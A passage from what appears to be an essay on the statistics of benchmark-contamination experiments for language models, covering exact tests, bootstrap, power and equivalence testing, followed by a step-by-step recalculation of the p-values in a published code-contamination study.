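If all five contaminated runs score higher than all five clean ones, only one of the 252 ways to label five of the ten runs as contaminated gives a difference that extreme in the predicted direction. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/252 (0.004) for a one-sided test and 2/252 (0.008) for a two-sided one. The difference can still be significant if the two groups overlap slightly. When every contaminated run is compared with every clean run, the two-sided Mann–Whitney test is significant at the 0.05 level if the contaminated run scores higher in at least 23 of the 25 comparisons. The p-value is 0.03 for 23 comparisons and 0.056 for 22.

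With matched runs, the labels can be exchanged only within each pair, so n pairs allow just 2ⁿ labelings.

| Runs per arm | Labelings, unmatched | Smallest two-sided p, unmatched | Labelings, matched | Smallest two-sided p, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.100 | 8 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.031 |

Both limits have come up in practice. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared three training runs per arm and got a p-value of exactly 0.10 on every metric. It notes that this results from complete separation, so it should not be read as a failure to find an effect. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on home sensor data, had five matched seeds and could not get a p-value below 0.0625 with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the matched differences by size.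 It therefore treated agreement across seeds as a consistency check and based its conclusions on a different method.

A t-test can give a much smaller p-value than a permutation test for the same number of runs, but it assumes that the results are normally distributed. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the results for the two corpora did not overlap, so a two-sided permutation test would give a p-value of 0.008, while Welch's t-test gave less than 0.001. Normality is hard to check with so few runs.

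### Resampling runs and problems together

The tests for several runs treat the benchmark's problems as fixed, so they can't support a claim about programming benchmarks in general. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which allows for chance in both the runs and the problems. A contamination experiment could use this method.

1. Draw seeds at random from those used, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original experiment. If the runs are matched, use the same draw for both arms. Otherwise, draw separately for each arm.
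2. Draw 500 problems from the 500 in the same way, and use that set for every run.
3. Compute the gap between the arms on the drawn runs and problems.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval, and the share of gaps below zero is the one-sided p-value.

Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 pre-training runs for each. One group had extra training on text with swapped gendered pronouns, and the other trained on such text from the start. The second method appeared to reduce bias more, with a bias score of 0.192 compared with 0.256 for the first. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the 60 occupations in the test gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. The seeds-only result supports a claim about those 60 occupations, but the evidence is too weak for a claim about occupations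 in general.

Leaving the seeds out of the resampling can also change a conclusion. In one comparison, *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* found an effect of 0.0037, with an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075 when it averaged over five seeds and resampled only the households. When it resampled the seeds too, the interval widened to −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the paper reported no effect.

However, the bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. For the average of five matched differences, a bootstrap interval over seeds is typically about a third narrower than the t-test's. If all five differences are positive, every resample has a positive average, so the bootstrap p-value is zero, while the exact one-sided test gives 0.031. The method is much safer with 25 runs per arm, as Sellam and colleagues had.

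A mixed-effects model is another way to account for both runs and problems. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) studied how language models carry grammatical rules from one language to another, and fitted such a model to 72 training runs. For a contamination experiment, it would take the form

log-odds that run r solves problem i = μ + β · (1 if r is contaminated, 0 if not) + aᵢ + bᵣ.

Here β is the effect of the leak, aᵢ is how easy problem i is, and bᵣ is the chance variation in run r. Without bᵣ, 500 answers from one run would count as 500 independent pieces of evidence about the leak. The statistical model can also include a separate leak effect for each problem, which makes sense if the code model memorizes some solutions and not others. The grammar study's 72 runs were a reasonable basis for estimating the spread between runs. With ten runs, the estimate would depend more on the prior,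 which is the range of values the analyst considers plausible in advance.

### One run at each dose

An experiment that trains one model per dose can't compare averages at each dose, but it can fit a line through all of the scores. Suppose a team trains six models with 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 copies of the benchmark and fits

score = α + β · log₂(1 + copies) + error.

The six doses are then evenly spaced from 0 to 5, and the error term includes random variation between runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points, the estimated rise from the lowest dose to the highest has a standard error of 1.8 points. Three runs at each of those two doses would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points for the same compute, but would leave the doses in between untested.

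The regression also depends on the shape of the curve. On MATH, scores hardly moved at low doses and then jumped. If that happened here between 15 and 31 copies, only one model would show the jump, and we couldn't tell it from a lucky seed. A sensible compromise is to repeat a few doses with different seeds, including zero and the highest dose, and use the spread among those runs as an estimate for every dose.

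In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) used a similar approach to compare 54 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. They trained most of the models only once, but repeated runs for five tokenizers and pooled the results into one estimate of the spread between runs. For overall scores, they counted a difference only if it was at least about twice the standard deviation expected between two runs. The estimate has seven degrees of freedom, or independent deviations, so the true spread could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2 times the estimate. Pooling also assumes that scores vary equally between runs in every condition, which may be false near a threshold dose.

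Some of the 54 tokenizers were almost identical, so Meister and colleagues grouped them into families and adjusted the standard errors to avoid counting near-copies as independent evidence. Dose experiments can have the same problem if several runs branch from one contaminated checkpoint.

### How many runs to train

Before training anything, the team should work out how large a gap its design could detect. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, the number of runs per arm needed to detect a gap of δ with 80% power is approximately

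n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² = 15.7σ²/δ².

For an assumed σ of 1.5 points and a gap of 3 points, the formula gives 3.9 runs per arm. But it treats σ as known, and σ has to be estimated for the t-test, which raises the requirement to five runs per arm. The table gives the smallest gap, in percentage points, that a two-sided t-test would detect with 80% power. For matched runs, that gap depends on ρ, the correlation between the arms' scores.

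| Runs per arm | Unmatched | Matched, ρ = 0.5 | Matched, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

If each run takes as many GPU-hours as one of Hubble's smallest models, five runs per arm take about 11,300 GPU-hours. Even then, the experiment would often miss a 2-point effect, and detecting a 1-point effect without matching would take about 37 runs per arm. The smallest detectable effect grows in proportion to σ. If σ is 2.5 points instead of 1.5, five unmatched runs per arm can detect only effects of 5 points or more. Planning for a σ above the pilot estimate is therefore safer.

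### Many comparisons and the direction of the test

A contamination experiment that scores four models at three stages on two benchmarks produces 24 score gaps to test. If the leak had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 71%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 24 tests the threshold becomes 0.002, which a two-sided permutation test with five runs per arm cannot reach. With that many runs, Bonferroni's correction allows at most six tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against any false positive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m for m tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Meister and colleagues used, instead limits the expected share of false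 positives among the significant results. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the k smallest as significant. For p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Holm's method, while all three are under Benjamini–Hochberg.

Naming one main result in advance avoids most of the penalty for making many comparisons. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* recorded 28 planned comparisons before running its main tests and labeled the other 12 exploratory. It reported Holm's correction across the 28 and across all 40.

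A team can also combine benchmarks into one test. Wang suggests adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of the number of scores, so z-scores of 1.5 on MBPP and 1.6 on HumanEval combine to 2.2. If both scores come from the same two trained models, a lucky seed may have raised both, and the combined result applies only to those models.

The team also has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test in advance. A one-sided test looks only for a higher score in the contaminated arm and halves the p-value when the gap is positive. In the MBPP example, the exact p-value falls from 0.057 to 0.028. Kübler and colleagues justify a one-sided test by noting that they care only whether compression makes a model worse. A one-sided test is harder to justify for contamination, because some experiments found lower scores at high doses, and the test could not have detected those drops.

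Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the scores is a mistake. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) computes one-sided p-values in the direction of the observed effect. A chance difference in either direction can then count as significant, so a threshold of 0.05 produces false positives 10% of the time when there is no real difference.

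### Claims that a leak had no effect

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a leak was harmless, because a small experiment can miss even a large effect. To support a claim of no effect, the team needs an equivalence test. The team first chooses a margin, the largest gap it would regard as unimportant, and then runs two one-sided tests: whether the true gap is less than plus the margin, and whether it is greater than minus the margin. Both tests reject at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between those two limits.

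With five unmatched runs per arm and a spread of 1.5 points, the 90% interval extends about 1.8 points on either side of the observed gap. The team could claim that the effect is within 2 points only if the observed gap were almost exactly zero. It would need about 11 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of supporting that claim when the leak has no effect.

By this standard, Kocyigit and Yildirim's near-zero gaps at the end of pre-training are weak evidence that the leak had no effect on MBPP. At a score of 50%, the 90% interval for a single pair of models extends about 5 points either side of the gap, even without allowing for variation between seeds, so a leak effect of 3 points could already have been present. The claim that post-training brought the effect back depends on how much the gap changed between the two stages, and that change needs its own test.

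Researchers need to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one that they know the results will satisfy. *Train the Sampler You Run* (2026) tested whether a language model that generates text in 8 steps is nearly as good as one that takes 16, with a margin of 0.03 on its measure of quality. The p-values were at most 0.002, but the paper acknowledges that the margin was set after the estimates were known.

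If no margin has an obvious justification, the team can report the largest effect that its interval leaves open. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) did this for a constraint on a model's weights, using three seeds per condition. At two of its training budgets, the effect on the loss changed sign from seed to seed. The paper reported that its intervals ruled out an improvement in the loss of more than 0.0049 at the smallest budget and 0.0003 at the largest. A contamination study could likewise report that five copies of MBPP raised the score by at most a stated number of points, and readers could judge whether that was small enough to ignore.

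## A published code study checked step by step

*Contamination Means Overestimation?*, published at the software engineering conference ISSTA in October 2026, mostly reports that leaks had no effect. It covers code translation, generation and summarization in Java and Python, and advises developers not to spend effort on benchmark items that have only partly leaked. That advice depends on the study's controls and statistics, and the paper includes enough numbers to check many of them.

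The study combines two kinds of experiment. In the retraining experiments, the team pre-trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch with and without the test items. In the renaming experiments, it compared how two unmodified large public models, LLaMA and StarCoder, scored on items from their training collections and on renamed versions of those items. Only the retraining experiments control what a model trains on.

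### Four forms of leak in three code tasks

The translation tasks are Java to C# and Python to Java. In the generation tasks, the model writes a Java or Python function from a description, and in the summarization tasks it writes a description of a function. Every test item therefore has an input and an output, which can leak in four ways:

- **Input only.** The corpus contains the Java function but not its C# translation. This is likely when the target language is new, such as ArkTS, a language for HarmonyOS apps.
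- **Output only.** The corpus contains the C# translation but not the Java function.
- **Unpaired.** The corpus contains both, but in separate documents. Projects often keep unit tests in different files from the functions they test, for example.
- **Paired.** Input and output appear together in one document, as when a comment describing a function stands directly above it.

The team scored code with CrystalBLEU and CodeBLEU, and summaries with BLEU and ROUGE-L. All four metrics measure similarity to a reference, so the study did not measure a contamination gap in pass@1.

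### Small models trained with the leak

RoBERTa (125 million parameters) learns to fill in masked tokens, while GPT-2 (150 million) learns to predict the next token. The team pre-trained the control models on either about 160,000 Java functions or about 250,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public code dataset. For the contaminated models, it replaced randomly chosen functions with up to 1,000 test items per task. It then fine-tuned every model on the task's ordinary training examples for 50 epochs and kept the version that did best on validation data.

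Pre-training also ran for 20 epochs, so each model was trained on every injected item 20 times, even though the corpus held only one copy. A thousand paired items make up about 0.6% of the Java functions and 0.4% of the Python ones. The paper lists the small scale of its contamination as a limitation and notes that real benchmarks are small too. But a benchmark of HumanEval's size would be a far smaller share of a web-scale corpus. A null result at this dose is more informative than one at a lower dose, if the experiment could have detected an effect.

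The table gives RoBERTa's average scores after full fine-tuning, in CodeBLEU for translation and generation and in BLEU for summaries.

| Task | Fine-tuning examples | Control | Input only | Output only | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 10,300 | 84.20 | 84.18 | 84.49 | 84.35 | 84.40 |
| Python to Java | 60,138 | 58.06 | 58.24 | 58.19 | 58.40 | 58.29 |
| Description to Java | 100,000 | 36.15 | 36.65 | 36.26 | 35.81 | 37.35 |
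| Description to Python | 22,500 | 30.46 | 30.41 | 30.59 | 30.72 | 30.61 |
| Java to description | 55,767 | 38.68 | 39.24 | 39.04 | 38.61 | 39.06 |
| Python to description | 100,000 | 37.09 | 37.39 | 36.99 | 37.06 | 37.51 |

None of the differences was significant, even when the complete pairs had leaked. The GPT-2 results were similar, with a score of 34.04 on Java to C# under paired contamination and 33.97 for the control.

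RoBERTa was unlikely to show much effect because, as the paper points out, filling in masked tokens is different from writing a whole program. GPT-2 is a fairer test, but it was very weak at code generation. Its CrystalBLEU score after fine-tuning was about 1 out of 100 for Java and 1.6 for Python, so those comparisons provide little evidence about a model that can do the task.

### GPT-2 with little or no fine-tuning

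To test whether fine-tuning had hidden the effect of contamination, the team scored the GPT-2 models from the paired experiment without fine-tuning. On Java to C# translation, the contaminated model had a CrystalBLEU score of 34.83 and the control 21.03, a gap of 13.8 points. After full fine-tuning, the scores were 30.94 and 30.88. The control gained nearly 10 points as it learned the task, and the contaminated model dropped nearly 4 as it lost some of what it had learned from the leaked data.

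The contaminated arm also scored significantly higher on the other five tasks. The paper gives these gaps as percentages of the control's score, which can make them look larger than they are. CodeBLEU on translation, for instance, rose by up to 315%, which is possible only if the control scored very low. For Java summarization, the 36% rise in BLEU was only from 0.83 to 1.13 on a scale of 0 to 100, so neither model could really do the task.

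The team then fine-tuned GPT-2 on only 500 examples per task and scored both arms after 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 epochs. The contaminated arm stayed significantly ahead through about the fifth epoch on almost every task, and then the gap gradually faded. On most tasks, both arms' scores fell before they rose. The team suggests that the models had learned to continue Java or Python code during pre-training, and that this habit conflicted with the new tasks at first.

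The difference in the amount of training helps explain the fading. Pre-training exposed the model to leaked pairs 20,000 times (1,000 items, 20 times each). Fine-tuning for five epochs on 500 examples adds only 2,500 exposures to ordinary pairs, while the full fine-tuning on Java to C# adds 515,000. A developer who fine-tunes on a few hundred examples therefore can't rely on the null results in the table above.

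It is less clear how much of the 13.8-point gap came from memorized answers. The control model's corpus contained only Java, so it included neither C# nor the marker that separates input from output in the injected pairs. The contaminated model was trained on both, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the language and format, which any thousand Java–C# pairs could have provided.

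The study had no placebo arm to separate these effects, although the team could have built one from the dataset's 10,300 training pairs. The fading doesn't separate them either, because fine-tuning teaches the control model C# and the format and also overwrites the contaminated model's memory of the answers.

### Large models scored on renamed items

The team could not retrain LLaMA (33 billion parameters) or StarCoder (15.5 billion), so they looked for leaked items in the collections the models' developers had drawn on. For LLaMA this was the GitHub data on Google BigQuery, which made up 4.5% of its training data. For StarCoder it was The Stack, 6.4 terabytes of source code. If an item appears in one of these collections, the model probably trained on it, but its presence does not show how often.

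The team assembled 100 items for each task and form of leak. For input-only leaks, it took a function from the collection and wrote a new translation or summary by hand. For output-only leaks, it took an output from the collection and wrote a new input. For paired leaks, it looked for functions with a usable description directly before them or directly after their first line.

Unpaired leaks were the hardest to find because the same function had to exist independently in two languages. Matching function names in the BigQuery data produced more than 60 million Python–Java candidates and 90 million Java–C# candidates. The team then compared the programs' size, keywords and order of operations, which left 29,318 Python–Java pairs and 13,462 Java–C# pairs, and picked 100 of each by hand.

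The renaming experiments cover only unpaired leaks for translation and only paired leaks for generation and summarization. The other combinations were too rare to test, because translations seldom appear in the same file as the original and descriptions seldom appear without their code.

The control for each set was a renamed version of the same 100 items. One author replaced parts of programmer-chosen names, for example turning `fieldName` into `fieldIdentifier`, and made matching changes in the input and the output. Control flow, data types and logic stayed the same, and another author checked the result. The share of tokens changed ranged from about 10% in some descriptions to 51% in the hand-written summaries of Java functions. Most lengths changed little, but the Java descriptions in StarCoder's output-only set grew from 87 to 97 tokens on average.

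Both models wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.1, with one solved example in the prompt. On items with a paired leak, they scored higher on the originals than on the renamed versions in all 16 comparisons. The advantage was 5.6% to 21.8% for generation, which was only 0.7 to 2.6 points, and 6.5% to 18.4% for summarization. The paper reports no significant advantage for any other form of leak.

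### Recalculating the p-values

The paper reports using a two-sided Mann–Whitney test with five runs per group. Without ties, the p-value depends only on how many of the 25 pairwise comparisons have the contaminated run scoring higher, so few values are possible. The table lists some of them. The two-sided values here and below are recalculations that do not appear in the paper.

| Comparisons won by the contaminated runs | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
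|---|---|---|
| 25 of 25 | 1/252 = 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 21 of 25 | 12/252 = 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 18 of 25 | 39/252 = 0.155 | 0.310 |
| 2 of 25 | 250/252 = 0.992 | 0.032 |
| 0 of 25 | 252/252 = 1.000 | 0.008 |

Most of the printed p-values match the one-sided column. The value 0.048 appears repeatedly, and an exact two-sided test without ties cannot produce it. The paper also prints 1.000 in places where every control run must have scored higher than every contaminated run, a difference that would be significant in a two-sided test. The p-values for the BLEU results on summaries, such as 0.296 and 0.676, are an exception and fit a common approximation to the two-sided test.

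The next table applies this to the paired leaks in LLaMA and StarCoder, for code generation and for summaries of Java.

| Model and task | Measure | Leaked items | Renamed items | Printed p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, description to Java | CrystalBLEU | 21.33 | 19.49 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| | CodeBLEU | 22.08 | 20.10 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| StarCoder, description to Java | CrystalBLEU | 27.90 | 25.35 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
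| | CodeBLEU | 27.06 | 25.20 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| LLaMA, description to Python | CrystalBLEU | 6.98 | 5.98 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| | CodeBLEU | 12.78 | 12.10 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| StarCoder, description to Python | CrystalBLEU | 5.75 | 4.72 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| | CodeBLEU | 10.56 | 9.32 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| LLaMA, Java to description | BLEU | 10.11 | 8.77 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| | ROUGE-L | 45.32 | 39.56 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
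| StarCoder, Java to description | BLEU | 11.60 | 9.92 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| | ROUGE-L | 47.87 | 40.42 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Five of the eight code-generation results are no longer significant, including all four for Java. The summarization results remain significant. Welch's t-test, computed from the printed averages and standard deviations, gives mostly the same results, with p-values above 0.05 for four of those five and about 0.04 for the fifth, StarCoder's CrystalBLEU score on Java.

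A one-sided test would be defensible here if the team had announced it, since paired leaks should raise scores. Since all 16 comparisons point the same way, it is also hard to believe that decoding noise alone produced them. The correction matters more for the partial leaks, because a one-sided test can't detect a deficit. These are some of the results that the paper counts as showing no effect:

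| Form of leak, model and task | Measure | Leaked items | Renamed items | Printed p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, LLaMA, Python to Java | CodeBLEU | 24.80 | 26.54 | 1.000 | 0.008 |
| Unpaired, StarCoder, Python to Java | CodeBLEU | 32.57 | 33.52 | 1.000 | 0.008 |
| Output only, StarCoder, description to Python | CrystalBLEU | 39.82 | 40.63 | 1.000 | 0.008 |
| Output only, StarCoder, description to Java | CodeBLEU | 48.61 | 51.07 | 0.992 | 0.032 |
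| Output only, StarCoder, Java to C# | CodeBLEU | 53.32 | 54.45 | 0.992 | 0.032 |

The renaming experiments included 40 comparisons on partial leaks. If the leaked and renamed sets were equally hard and the comparisons were independent, chance would produce an average of fewer than one deficit this clear across all 40.

The renamed items were probably a little easier, by roughly 1 to 2.5 points in these cases, since having seen a Java function is unlikely to make a model worse at producing it. Differences of that size could hide a real benefit from a partial leak, and they are as large as most of the gaps in code generation that the paper attributes to paired leaks.

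In those paired comparisons, renaming may have had the opposite effect. A model translating a function can copy the names from the input, but a model writing one from a short description has to predict many of them, and any model is more likely to predict `fieldName` than `fieldIdentifier`. The renamed reference would then be harder to match even without memorization.

The description lengths fit this explanation. Descriptions in the paired sets averaged 29 to 51 tokens. In the output-only sets, where the renamed items often scored higher, the team's own descriptions averaged 87 to 217 tokens and may have specified more of the names. Scoring a clean model on both versions would have tested this, but the study did not include one.

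Remembering the original items may also have helped the models with the renamed ones. The team concedes that it cannot guarantee the renamed items were new to the models, but expects this to affect only the strength of the results.

The five repetitions do not address any of this. For LLaMA and StarCoder, the same model generated outputs for the same items five times, so the p-values account only for randomness in decoding. The results also depend on which items were chosen. If the score change from renaming has a standard deviation of 10 points across items, the average change over 100 items has a standard error of 1 point. All but one of the eight code-generation gaps would then be within two standard errors of zero.

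*Quantifying Memorization Advantage in Code LLMs* (2026), a broader study, also suggests caution about generalizing from two models. It used altered inputs to compare how eight open code models, including StarCoder, handle data they have probably seen and data that is new to them. It covered 19 benchmark datasets and reported significant variation.

### Repeated runs and a shared control in the retraining experiments

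The value of the five repetitions in the retraining experiments depends on which part of training the team repeated. The team reports repeating all experiments five times, but not whether this included pre-training. If each combination of model, task and form of leak had its own pre-trained model, the team needed 52 pre-trained models, or 260 with five repetitions. The models are small enough that the reported total of 3,500 GPU-hours, which also covers fine-tuning, could be enough for either number.

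Some scores vary very little between runs. For example, GPT-2's five CrystalBLEU scores on Java to C# after a paired leak have a standard deviation of 0.02 points, which would be surprising if the five models had been pre-trained from different starting weights. If the team pre-trained only once per condition, all five scores reflect the same random variation in pre-training, and the tests compare individual pre-trained models rather than measuring the effect of the leak.

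The same control averages appear in the comparisons for all four forms of leak, so the study seems to have used one set of control runs for all of them. This saves a lot of computing, but if those runs happen to score unusually high or low, all four results shift at once.

GPT-2's CrystalBLEU scores on Python to Java may be an example. The control averaged 14.29, while the models with input-only, unpaired and paired leaks averaged 14.02, 14.12 and 14.09. In a two-sided test, the deficits for input-only and paired leaks would be significant, and the one for unpaired leaks nearly so. That the control scored slightly high by chance is more plausible than that three different leaks each did harm. It would be a mistake to count these deficits as three separate findings, or four null results against one control as four independent confirmations.

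### What the null results rule out

The paper reports p-values without intervals for the gaps, but its averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate them. Take RoBERTa on Java to C# after a paired leak, which scored 84.40 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The control scored 84.20 with a standard deviation of 0.19. Using Welch's method, the 95% interval for the gap is

0.20 ± 2.34 × √[(0.25² + 0.19²)/5] = 0.20 ± 0.33,

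or −0.13 to 0.53 points. This is a fairly strong null result. A gain of 0.53 points is what the model would get if about 34 of the 1,000 test items rose from an average score to a perfect one, so after full fine-tuning the leak can't have let RoBERTa reproduce many answers that it would otherwise have gotten wrong. The interval treats the 1,000 items as fixed, and it is too narrow if the team did not repeat pre-training.

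Other null results are much weaker. When RoBERTa generated Java from descriptions, it scored 37.35 with a paired leak and 36.15 without. The standard deviations were 1.38 and 0.89, so the interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 2.9 points. The gain could therefore be as large as 8% over the control, which would exceed all the code-generation gaps in LLaMA and StarCoder. The paper reports both comparisons as "no significant difference", but only the Java to C# comparison comes close to showing that the leak had no effect.

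### Whether partial leaks can be ignored

The team draws three practical conclusions:

- Developers who clean pre-training data need not spend effort on code that matches only part of a benchmark item, or whose input and output appear separately.
- Researchers need not keep building new benchmarks for tasks such as translation and unit test generation, where leaks are usually unpaired.
- Small models that will be fine-tuned are safe from leaks in pre-training.

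The conclusion about fine-tuned models has the best support, but only for fine-tuning as extensive as in this study, with at least 10,000 examples and 50 epochs. It should not be extended to the post-training of larger models, where Kocyigit and Yildirim found gaps that were close to zero after pre-training and reappeared later.

The case for ignoring partial leaks is weaker, because neither kind of experiment was well suited to detecting their effect. The team tested partial leaks in RoBERTa and GPT-2 only after full fine-tuning, when even a paired leak had no visible effect. It ran GPT-2 without fine-tuning only for the paired leak, which then had an effect of 13.8 points. A null result for an output-only leak after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that such leaks are harmless. In LLaMA and StarCoder, differences in difficulty between the original and renamed items could have hidden an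 effect of a point or two. The study did not test unit test generation.

Some outside evidence also supports the opposite conclusion. Riddell and colleagues searched StarCoder's training data only for reference solutions, with or without an accompanying description, and their MBPP results suggest that those solutions helped the model. Some of the matching functions probably had descriptions nearby. But the researchers ran the model's programs against tests, which makes their result more relevant to benchmark scores than a similarity measure would be.

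Kocyigit and colleagues also found some gain from partial leaks in machine translation. Jiang and colleagues found some gain on English text, but *Contamination Means Overestimation?* points out that they ran no significance tests.

Partial and paired leaks are also hard to tell apart in code. A function's name and parameters often describe what it does, and programmers tend to put comments next to their code, so a file that seems to contain only a HumanEval solution may also contain the prompt. A developer who searches a corpus for reference solutions will find both paired and output-only leaks, and sorting them to keep the output-only ones could take more work than deleting both.

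Giving priority to paired leaks is sensible because they have the largest effects in this study and in the translation experiments. But the evidence does not justify leaving known solutions in a training corpus just because their descriptions are missing. The team could test its advice with little extra work by scoring the GPT-2 models it has already trained on partial leaks, without fine-tuning them. Ideally, it would also score a control that has seen the target language and the same format.
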